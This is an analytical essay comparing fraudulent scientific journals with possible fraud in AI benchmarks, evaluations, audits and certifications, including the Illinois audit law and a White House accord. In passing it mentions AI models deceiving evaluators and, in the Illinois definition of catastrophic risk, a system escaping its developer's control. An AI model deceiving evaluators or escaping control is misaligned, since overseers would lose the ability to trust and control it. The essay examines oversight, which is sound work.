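# Predatory, hijacked and hacked journals as a model for fraud in AI audits, evaluator websites and benchmarks

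## What are predatory, hijacked and hacked journals?

Fraudulent scientific journals charge researchers to publish papers but skip the checks that make a published paper credible. Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, sorted them into three levels. Predatory journals operate under their own names and sell superficial or invented review, hijacked journals are counterfeit copies of real journals, and hacked journals are real journals whose website or review process someone has taken over.

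Companies, institutes and university groups now do similar checking for artificial intelligence. They test and rank AI systems and audit the firms that build them. Customers, insurers and regulators act on the results, often without having paid for the tests or seen them run. The same three frauds might occur in this work too, but that is only a guess by analogy, and how good a guess it is depends on how journals work when nobody is cheating.

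### How an article gets published

*Understanding the publication process*, a guide for authors from the open-access publisher PLOS, describes seven steps that follow when a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal. Staff check that the submission is complete, and an editor who knows the subject decides whether it fits the journal and can reject it immediately. If the editor doesn't reject it, it goes to peer review, in which other researchers check the manuscript before the journal accepts it. The editor recruits reviewers with the relevant expertise, who typically get about two weeks to send comments. The editor weighs the comments and decides, the author revises, and the reviewers may look again. After a last technical check, the journal formally accepts the paper. At many journals, only the people involved in this process ever see the reviewers' comments.

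Subscription journals charge readers, mostly through libraries. Open-access journals let anyone read for free, and some charge the author an article processing charge, a fee for publishing an accepted article. Charging this fee is not in itself a sign of fraud. *Gold Open Access 2026* (Crawford, 2026) examined 21,174 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a curated list, and found that 64% charge authors nothing. The journals that do charge published 72% of the articles, at an average list price of $2,311. But a publisher that earns money only when it accepts an article has an obvious reason to accept it.

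The last stage, indexing, happens outside the journal. Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science catalogue articles from journals they have selected, and many universities treat a listing as proof that a journal is legitimate. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* requires journals in Scopus to have a registered serial number (an ISSN), a public description of their peer review, a publication history and a statement on ethics. A board of outside experts then judges the content and the journal's standing. The board can later re-evaluate a journal and drop it, but articles already in the database normally stay there, so their authors keep the credit. Eriksson (2017) complained in *What should we do about predatory publishing?* that low-quality journals get onto reputable lists without much difficulty.

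### Why a publication is worth money

Researchers need publications for jobs, promotions and grants, and some universities pay cash for them. A bylaw of İzmir Ekonomi Üniversitesi, in Turkey, sets a base of 1,000 euros per article and scales it by the journal's quartile, the quarter of a ranking it falls into. An article in a top-quartile journal in the main Web of Science lists earns the full base amount, and one in a bottom-quartile Scopus journal earns 35% of it. Under its *Revised Policies in Granting of Publication Incentive*, the University of Southern Mindanao, in the Philippines, offers staff 60,000 pesos (roughly 1,000 US dollars) for a paper in a top-quartile journal. *Study reveals ‘cash for papers’ rewards in China* (Banks, 2017) reports on policies at 100 Chinese universities between 1999 and 2016, with rewards from $30 to $165,000 per paper.

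*Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* (2026), a study of Thai universities, argues, plausibly, that many universities in middle-income countries reward the journal's rank rather than the quality of the work because they lack the means to assess research directly. They rely on the journal and the database to judge it for them. An author then has a reason to pay for publication in a listed journal without caring about the review.

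The buyer can expect to go undetected for a while, because the people who rely on a publication record rarely open the journals and so are unlikely to notice even a visibly shoddy website. Rick Anderson, a university librarian, pointed out in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) that hiring committees mostly encounter a publication as one line on a CV. On the CV, a citation to a fake journal looks exactly like a citation to a real one.

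### Orduña-Malea's three levels

**Predatory journals** are the first level. Orduña-Malea describes publishers who run them primarily as a business. They charge for each article they publish, so they accept as many as they can, and they attract manuscripts by offering review that is fast, superficial or sometimes entirely fabricated. Some journals start out this way, while others had a good reputation until a predatory publisher bought them.

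*Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher, Cobey and 32 co-authors, 2019), a comment article in *Nature*, describes a woman it calls Jane, who had exhausted the standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions that seemed to both of them to offer real hope. Her son-in-law, one of the comment's co-authors, recognised the journal as predatory, which meant that probably nobody had vetted the therapy. Jane had paid the journal nothing. She was a relying party, someone who acts on a check that another person paid for.

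**Hijacked journals**, the second level, are copies of legitimate journals made by outsiders. In *Improper legitimization of hijacked journals through citations*, Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues (2022) define the hijackers as cyber-criminals who clone a legitimate journal's title, ISSN and other identifying data and collect fees without any peer review. According to Orduña-Malea, a hijacker can build a website for a journal that has none, register an address that closely resembles the real one, or buy the journal's own address after the owner lets it lapse. Hijackers fill the back issues with plagiarised or invented articles. One of his examples is the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, which somebody cloned at an address resembling that of the journals portal of CSIC, Spain's national research council.

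A **hacked journal**, the third kind, is a real journal with a real website, but someone has gained unauthorised access to its administrative area and can alter the review process or what the journal publishes. Orduña-Malea's example is an attack on the servers of the University of Barcelona's journals portal. He also counts manipulation that needs no break-in. For example, an author might invent a co-author, which editors often fail to check. If an editor looking for a reviewer on the same subject later picks the invented person, the author ends up reviewing his own work.

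The evidence for this third level is weaker than for the other two. Orduña-Malea says attackers who break into university portals often do so to plant links that raise fraudulent sites in search results, or to steal data for ransom. He names no journal where an intruder rewrote a review. He also describes the invented reviewer only as a possibility, although he mentions a researcher who listed his cat as a co-author for years.

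### Three questions that separate the levels

Three questions are enough to tell the levels apart. They apply equally well to an AI auditor or a benchmark website because none is specific to publishing. "The checker" is whoever offers the review, and "the site" is the web pages and submission system that a customer deals with.

| | Does the checker use its own name? | Does the rightful owner control the site? | Is the checking real? |
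|---|---|---|---|
| Sound journal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predatory journal | Yes | Yes | No, or barely |
| Hijacked journal | No | No | No |
| Hacked journal, by break-in | Yes | Not fully | Only where the intruder leaves it alone |
| Hacked journal, from within | Yes | Yes | Not for the rigged papers |

An outsider can usually answer the first two questions with some effort, by writing to the real editor or by following an article's permanent identifier to see where it leads. The second question is about control because the web address alone is not always enough to identify a hijacked journal. A hijacker may have bought the journal's genuine address after it lapsed.

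The third question is much harder to answer, because the reviewers' work is mostly hidden. It also matters most, since the first two questions have the same answers for a sound journal, a predatory journal and a journal rigged from within. The two kinds of fraud differ in who knows about them. The owner of a predatory journal profits from the missing review, whereas the owner of a rigged journal may be among the people deceived, and honest papers sent to the rigged journal can still get a proper review.

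### The argument over the word "predatory"

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory publishers" in 2010 and kept a well-known list of suspects until 2017. People disagreed about what belonged on such a list. In April 2019, 43 participants from ten countries, including publishers, funders, researchers and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on a definition. Reaching one took 12 hours of discussion, a three-round survey and two further rounds of revision.

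The definition that Grudniewicz and colleagues published calls predatory journals and publishers "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". It adds four marks by which to recognise them, not all of which need be present:

- false or misleading statements, such as invented impact factors (an impact factor is a score based on citations) or a misrepresented editorial board
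- departures from accepted editorial practice, such as having no policy on retractions
- a lack of transparency about fees, contacts or how the journal reaches decisions
- aggressive, indiscriminate invitations to submit papers

The Ottawa group deliberately left bad peer review and intent to deceive off that list. It judged the quality of peer review currently impossible to assess, since many legitimate journals also keep their reviews private, and it found intent hard to establish from outside. This is awkward for anyone using Orduña-Malea's typology, because its first level depends on peer review, which the group decided it could not measure. The four marks on the list are proxies that pick out journals that behave as if their peer review were fake.

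In contrast to the Ottawa definition of the same year, *Predatory Publishing* (2019), a discussion document from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), defined the practice as systematic for-profit publication carried out deceptively or fraudulently and with no regard for quality assurance. This is closer to what most people mean by "predatory", but harder to apply to a particular journal. Schultz, Sterman and colleagues (2023), in *The Notion and Assessment of “Predatory” in Scholarly Publishing*, called the Ottawa definition "illuminating but non-instructive" and saw no evidence that the wider field had accepted it. Šamárek and Martinek (2025), in *Unveiling the Predators*, still found no universally accepted definition and adopted the Ottawa wording as the best available common denominator.

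The label also has critics. "Predatory" implies prey, but COPE notes that some authors submit to these journals knowing what they are. Anderson objected that the word lumps together conduct that has little in common. He asked, for example, whom a lazy reviewer is preying on. He proposed "bad faith" instead, then "deceptive" a few months later. The Ottawa group considered "deceptive", "dark" and "illegitimate", but kept "predatory" because scholars already recognised the word and replacing it would have taken effort better spent on the problem.

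Another complaint is that the word "predatory" protects incumbents. Andrès, in *Predatory journal?*, argues that established publishers use it to discredit newcomers who are merely faster and more open. He has a stake in the argument, because he edits a journal owned by MDPI, a large open-access publisher that Beall once listed. Schultz and colleagues make much the same point without defending a journal of their own against the charge. They note that *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* do not give details of their editorial board members, which Beall would have counted against an open-access journal.

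### Where the typology is weak

Orduña-Malea concedes that the boundary between fraud and low quality is often blurred. An underfunded journal and a dishonest one can both have a clumsy website and hurried reviews. Published lists also disagree about which journals are predatory. Šamárek and Martinek describe a comparison of two blacklists and two whitelists in which 72 journals appeared as legitimate on one list and predatory on another. They also describe a test in which an automated detector flagged 88% of 50 prestigious business journals as suspected predators.

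*Time to stop talking about 'predatory journals'* (Eriksson and Helgesson, 2017) offers the most useful revision, which is to split the category into deceptive journals and low-quality ones. One clear deception is enough to call a journal deceptive, while low quality is a matter of degree. On this view, a journal that openly offers a quick, light review may be bad, but it commits fraud only if it describes that review as something more. The third question in the table therefore has to be read together with what the checker promised.

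"Hacked" has a different problem because it covers both intruders who use stolen passwords and reviewers who do not exist. Better security would stop only the intruders. The table therefore gives break-ins and inside manipulation separate rows, although not everyone who manipulates the process is strictly an insider, since an author who invents a reviewer may hold no post at the journal. The term was used loosely before Orduña-Malea. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) had already paired "hijacked and hacked" journals, and under that heading it described an established Elsevier journal that published some 400 problematic articles, without mentioning any break-in.

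Some frauds do not fit neatly into one level. Anderson's typology in *Deceptive publishing* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2015) includes "masqueraders", journals whose titles falsely imply a link to a distinguished-sounding society that does not exist. These titles copy nobody, so there is no rightful owner to ask about. He also describes the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, which Elsevier published as objective scholarship but which was actually promotion for a pharmaceutical company. The three questions have the same answers for this journal as for a predatory one, but its purpose was to make readers believe its contents rather than to overcharge hopeful authors.

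## Who tests, ranks and audits AI systems, and who pays for it?

Peer review is normally the only outside check a scientific paper gets before publication. An AI system can get as many as five: benchmark scores, a place on a public leaderboard, an outside evaluation before release, an audit of the company that built it, and a certificate for a product that uses it. Different organisations do these checks, and different people pay for them. That matters for the comparison with journals, because a fraudulent checker needs a customer who will pay for a good result and someone else who will believe it.

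| Check | Who performs it | Who usually pays | What the checker can see | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The developer, or an outside tester | Whoever runs the test, sometimes a sponsor | The model's answers | Buyers, researchers, journalists |
| Public leaderboard | A company or research group that ranks many models | Investors, subscribers, sometimes the developers | The model's answers | Buyers, investors, developers |
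| Outside evaluation before release | Government institutes and specialist groups | Taxpayers, donors or the developer | An unreleased model, plus whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer, governments, the public |
| Audit of a developer | An independent auditor | The developer | Internal records, staff and systems, within the agreed scope | Regulators, boards, insurers, customers |
| Certificate for an AI vendor | An assessment or accounting firm | The vendor | The vendor's controls, and tests of its product | Business customers |

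### Scores and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their own models on benchmarks and publish the scores at release, often in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the risks the developer found. At that point, nobody outside the company has checked the scores. Outside groups such as Epoch AI, a research institute, also build benchmarks and run models on them. To test a model, they usually only need to be able to send it questions, and anyone can buy that access.

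An outside tester can still have financial ties to a developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not mention the funding when it first published the benchmark in November 2024. It later said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems. This is a problem even if nobody cheated, because anyone comparing OpenAI's score with a rival's would have wanted to know about the company's role.

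A leaderboard ranks many models by one method. Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models to the same question and ranks models by the visitors' votes. It is now a venture-backed company that sells evaluation services to developers, including some it ranks. Artificial Analysis combines the results of many benchmarks into an index and sells more detailed data to businesses. These companies don't charge for a place in the public ranking, so they look more like a newspaper that takes advertising from firms it covers than like a predatory journal.

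*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by 48 authors, notes that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. It calls these assessments valuable but not sufficient. Outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

### Testing a model before release

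Taxpayers fund two government bodies that test AI models before public release, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

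Private groups do similar work. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and METR measures how well they carry out long tasks on their own. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to their models.

The main difficulty for evaluators is getting access to developers' non-public information. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually share it under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An honest evaluator can therefore still produce a report that covers only what the developer wanted covered. Aswad (2026) raises a similar doubt in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asking whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful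 oversight.

The White House has written a framework for vetting the most capable AI models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Anyone outside that group would learn little from hearing that a model had passed, because they couldn't find out what it had to pass.

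A compulsory test does not necessarily stop a release either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework centered on a mandatory CAISI evaluation. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. How much the test constrained developers would depend on how many staff CAISI had to run it.

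### What a frontier AI audit is supposed to be

Testing a model and auditing its developer are different jobs. An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, acted on the results and kept the model secure.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The proposal deals mainly with closed-weight models, whose parameters the developer does not publish.

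Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company rather than one model, because a dangerous system can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. They might need to inspect the model's internals, training records and minutes of decisions, and to interview staff.

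Audits would vary in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence the findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
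| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, even the best existing assessments depend heavily on the developer telling the truth. Many people who hear "independently audited" probably assume the auditor would have caught a lie. On this scale, only AAL-4 provides that assurance, and nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit.

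The levels also don't deal with dishonest auditors. They describe how much an auditor saw and how thoroughly it checked, so they help a reader only if the auditor reports both truthfully. A sham auditor could print "AAL-2" on its report as easily as a predatory journal prints "peer reviewed" on its website. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and separately propose disclosure of financial ties, an accreditation programme and a supervisory body for auditors.

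The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the safety-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence from more auditing. Not every author endorses every claim, according to the paper. This potential gain is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their low opinion of current practice, which doesn't help organisations already in the business.

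### Certificates for companies that sell AI products

Most businesses buy AI from a vendor that has built a product on somebody else's model. The vendor may have a few dozen employees and no connection to frontier safety research, but its customers still want to know whether the product will leak their data or do something destructive.

Assessment firms sell certificates and reports to meet this demand. One common report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. The AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, wrote the criteria. It has now joined with the AI Underwriting Company to offer SOC 2 alongside AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the joint offering as a mix of established assurance practice and technical testing, with new tests every quarter as risks change.

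The vendor pays for the work and the customer relies on it, just as authors pay article processing charges for papers that readers rely on. But Desai points out that accountants and security assessors have spent decades building rules on competence, independence and quality control. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in buyers caring about such rules.

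A vendor can hold a good certificate even if nobody has examined the model it rents. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the frontier model the company uses. A vendor might have excellent passwords, logs and staff training and still know very little about why that model behaves as it does.

### What Illinois requires

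No US law required AI developers to hire an auditor until July 6, 2026, when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's terms in detail.

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only particular kinds of event, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

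Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the framework duty begins on January 1, 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists disclosure statements and whistleblower protections among the duties that begin earlier, in January 2027.

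Every year the developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The main terms are these:

- **Competence.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- **Contents.** The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.
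- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **Retention.** The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

The auditor must be independent, but the developer hires it. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to give the developer a favorable report.

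The competence rule requires "demonstrated competence" but leaves open how an auditor must demonstrate it, and to whom. Levi and colleagues mention no licence, examination or register of approved auditors. Accountants audit financial statements against generally accepted standards, but there is no obvious equivalent for checking whether a company has properly assessed the risk that its model will help someone make a nerve agent.

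The Act lists topics that a developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. The developer writes its own thresholds and commitments, and the Act obliges it to comply with them. An auditor checking compliance will therefore spend much of its time comparing the developer's conduct with the developer's own promises, so a company that promises little might pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

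State officials may not see much more than the public. Levi and colleagues say the developer publishes a redacted copy and transmits "it" to the state, and they mention no separate right for the state to obtain the full report. If officials receive only the redacted version, they will have trouble telling whether a bland report reflects a well-run company, a weak audit or heavy redaction.

Under the penalties that Levi and colleagues describe, a developer can pay up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. They describe no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report, although ordinary contract or fraud law might still apply.

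California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much the same companies as the Illinois law but do not require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states impose duties of transparency, safety and incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people rather than 50.

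Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The effect will probably reach beyond Illinois, because developers offer the same models across the country and anyone will be able to read and cite the published reports.

### What the White House accord leaves open

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

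Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
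4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the fixes

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that follows the document closely, companies agree to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The wording is short and does not specify the auditor's qualifications, define independence or set a rule on fees. Desai found the same gap and observed that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour.

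"Operating as intended" is also a modest test, because the company decides what its controls are for. If it intends them to catch only the most blatant misuse, and they do, an honest auditor can report success. In a related example from Desai, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

The accord also does less than Illinois to make the findings public. Its reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the news agency's account mentions no duty to publish them. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but without a published report, that confidence would have to come from knowing that an audit took place.

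Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord, and said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the commitments into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said that other questions remained unanswered.

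### Should private firms do the auditing?

Illinois and the White House have created demand for audit reports before anyone has decided who is allowed to write them. How worrying this is depends partly on what one expects from a private audit market.

Supporters of outside evaluation think the present arrangement is worse. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, quoted by the blog anintent, complained that "the AI companies grade their own homework". Developers are under pressure to release models quickly, and their safety staff may feel it. An outsider is less exposed to that pressure and may notice things that a close-knit team has stopped questioning.

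Brundage and colleagues add an economic argument for audits. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can advertise the same claims. If buyers can't tell them apart, the careful developer has higher costs and no benefit from them. A credible audit lets buyers see the difference. It also saves each buyer from investigating the model alone, and gives insurers some basis for setting premiums.

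They want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to do the work. An auditor with several clients could also carry good practice from one to another. This case is reasonable, but it depends on the auditors being credible. Buyers who can't judge a developer's safety may not be able to judge an auditor's rigour either, and then a cheap auditor can undercut a careful one, just as a careless developer can undercut a careful one.

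The market for frontier audits would also be small, because few companies build frontier models. An auditor with only five or six possible customers could lose a large share of its income by offending one of them. But there would be only a handful of reports a year, and journalists, rivals and researchers could read every one closely. Predatory journals have never faced that scrutiny. A sham audit might be easier to hide among vendor certificates, because there are far more vendors and much less public interest in any one of them.

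Brundage and colleagues favour private audits and want the number of auditors to grow rapidly, but they warn that the work could decline into box-ticking.

Audit standards can develop after the demand for them appears, and Illinois has left about 18 months between the signing of its Act and the start of developers' audit duty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. In November, after Illinois had passed its law and six companies had promised to bring in outsiders, Desai was still asking for minimum qualifications.

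## How do predatory journals make money, and are their authors deceived?

A predatory journal earns money only from the papers it accepts, so careful review would mean paying staff to check papers and losing the fees on the ones it rejected.

A predatory publisher puts up websites for a range of journals, emails researchers to ask for manuscripts, accepts what they send and invoices them. In a remark reprinted by the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, said these publishers offer to review a paper for $500 or $1,000 but "just take the PDF and post it on their website."

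### What a journal saves by not reviewing

In an invented example, two journals each receive 1,000 manuscripts a year, charge $200 per accepted article and spend $20 to post each one online. One also spends $100 per manuscript on staff who check it, find reviewers and remind them to send comments, and it accepts 30% of submissions. The other skips review and accepts everything.

| | Careful journal | Journal that skips review |
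|---|---|---|
| Articles accepted | 300 | 1,000 |
| Income from fees | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of review | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cost of posting | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | $46,000 loss | $180,000 profit |

The careful journal's accepted authors also pay for reviewing the papers it rejects. Its break-even fee is the cost of reviewing one manuscript divided by the acceptance rate, plus the cost of posting. That is $100 ÷ 0.3 + $20, or about $353. If it accepted only 10%, it would need to charge $1,020. To match the other journal's profit while accepting 30%, it would have to charge about $953.

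The example leaves out that a good reputation lets a journal charge more, which is the main reason honest open-access journals don't all go broke or turn bad. *'Predatory' open access* (Shen and Björk, 2015) found that authors paid predatory journals an average of $178 per article, while reputable open-access journals with fees charged around $900 to $1,000. Authors pay the difference because colleagues and employers respect the journal, and a journal that published anything it was sent would eventually lose that respect. Its academic editors also have their own reputations to protect, and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) can drop a journal that doesn't meet its criteria.

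A journal's reputation changes slowly, so an owner who doesn't care about the long run can make money from it. Investors bought *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* from a respectable Canadian publisher that had run it for 17 years, and introduced a fee of $1,200 per article. According to Shen and Björk, the journal went from 63 articles in 2013 to more than 1,000 in 2014. At the list price, those would have brought in over $1.2 million. The journal still had its impact factor in 2014.

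### Two undercover tests

For *Science*'s *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, the scientist and journalist John Bohannon tested in 2013 whether open-access journals would catch an obviously bad paper. He wrote a fake study of a cancer drug made from lichen and sent versions of it to 304 journals, each from a different publisher. Molecular biologists at Harvard helped him make the flaws obvious and boring. The paper claimed that larger doses slowed cancer cells more, but its own graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received alcohol, which is toxic to cells, and the comparison cells had not.

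By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The remaining 49 seemed abandoned or were still deciding. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Of the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list of suspected predators accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ.

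Some of the journals that accepted the paper were published by Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage, and the Sage journal sent an invoice for $3,100. *PLOS ONE*, which also charges authors, asked about the treatment of animals and then rejected the paper within two weeks for its scientific quality. So a journal that charges authors can still reject bad work, and one from a well-known publisher may accept a paper that nobody there has read.

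Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so he had no control group. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) explained that the results therefore can't show that open-access journals review papers worse than subscription journals do. They do show that many new publishers review badly, some of them deceptively. Bohannon also left out the handful of publishers that charge a fee on submission. Their journals earn money from rejected papers too, so they have less reason to accept bad ones, and it would have been useful to see whether they did better. One fake paper per publisher is also weak evidence about the average article. The gap between 82% and 45% is harder to dismiss, since both groups received essentially the same paper.

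For *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (2017), Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues invented a scientist called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud"), who had no journal articles, citations or reviewing experience. In 2015 they applied on her behalf to join the editorial boards of 360 journals.

| Where the team found the journals | Applications | Journals that appointed her |
|---|---|---|
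| Beall's list | 120 | 40 |
| DOAJ | 120 | 8 |
| Journals with an official impact factor | 120 | 0 |

Four journals immediately made her editor-in-chief. The replies also show that some of these publishers find customers by offering editors a share of the money. One offered her 40% of the profits from a conference, and another offered 30% of the revenue she brought in if she launched a new journal. Many wanted her to recruit paying authors more than to judge manuscripts. They also used editors' names to make their websites look respectable.

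This test has a comparison group, but Sorokowski and colleagues grouped journals by list rather than by who pays, so it doesn't provide the comparison missing from Bohannon's. More than half the journals in each group neither appointed Szust nor replied. Five of the 48 that appointed her later disputed it. A journal could also be careless about its editorial board and still review papers properly, although some of the offers Szust received make that hard to believe.

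### How big is the market?

The estimate that researchers still cite is more than ten years old. Shen and Björk started from Beall's list in September 2014, found 11,873 journals on the publishers' websites and examined a sample of 613, chosen to include both small and large publishers. They estimated that about 8,000 of the journals were active and had published 420,000 articles in 2014, up from 53,000 in 2010. The remaining third were empty websites, which cost a publisher little to keep open.

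At $178 per article, the predatory market was worth about $74 million a year. Reputable open-access journals took in an estimated $244 million in 2013, and subscriptions to scholarly journals brought in about $10.5 billion. Predatory publishing was therefore a small business, even though it produced a large number of articles. Publishers with 10 to 99 journals, which charged an average of $104 per article, had overtaken the biggest publishers, which charged $796.

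Shen and Björk call their results rough and put the error on the 2014 total at about 91,000 articles. They used list prices, so discounts would reduce the $74 million. They also relied on Beall's judgement of who was predatory, and their sample included *Remote Sensing*, a journal with an impact factor of 2.6 that many researchers would not call predatory.

A newer screening covers more journals but measures something different. Acuña's team trained an AI system on the DOAJ's records of acceptable and suspicious journals, then ran it on nearly 15,200 open-access journals. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1000 questionable scientific journals* (2025) reports that the system flagged more than 1,400. Human experts checked some of them, and the team used the results to estimate that about 350 of those flagged were probably legitimate, which leaves more than 1,000 questionable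 journals.

The system examines a journal's website, content and publication records, but it has no access to the reviews. We also can't use its count to judge whether the market has grown since 2014, because the team started from a different set of journals and didn't estimate anyone's income. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses that Acuña founded a company that sells research-integrity tools, so he may benefit if people think such screening is needed and works.

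The market doesn't seem to depend much on readers, since an author who needs a line on a CV can do without citations. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, checked 8.7 million references in papers posted to the arXiv repository in 2025. At most an estimated 0.068% were to a journal, conference or publisher on a list of suspected predatory outlets. Most of the papers were in computer science, physics or mathematics, so the share could be much higher in medicine.

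### The case against OMICS

The main legal test of this business is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against OMICS, a publisher in Hyderabad, India, that advertised more than 700 journals. The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, sued in August 2016, alleging that OMICS had deceived its authors. Judge Gloria Navarro agreed, without a trial, in *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2019). OMICS had answered most of the evidence with general denials.

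| What OMICS advertised | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Peer review of every article | It approved some papers within days, and some authors got no comments. The FTC said that only 49% of 69,000 published articles showed any sign of review. |
| 50,000 expert editors and reviewers | It could name 14,598 editors, and produced evidence that 380 had agreed to serve. |
| High impact factors | It had calculated them itself from Google Scholar searches. |
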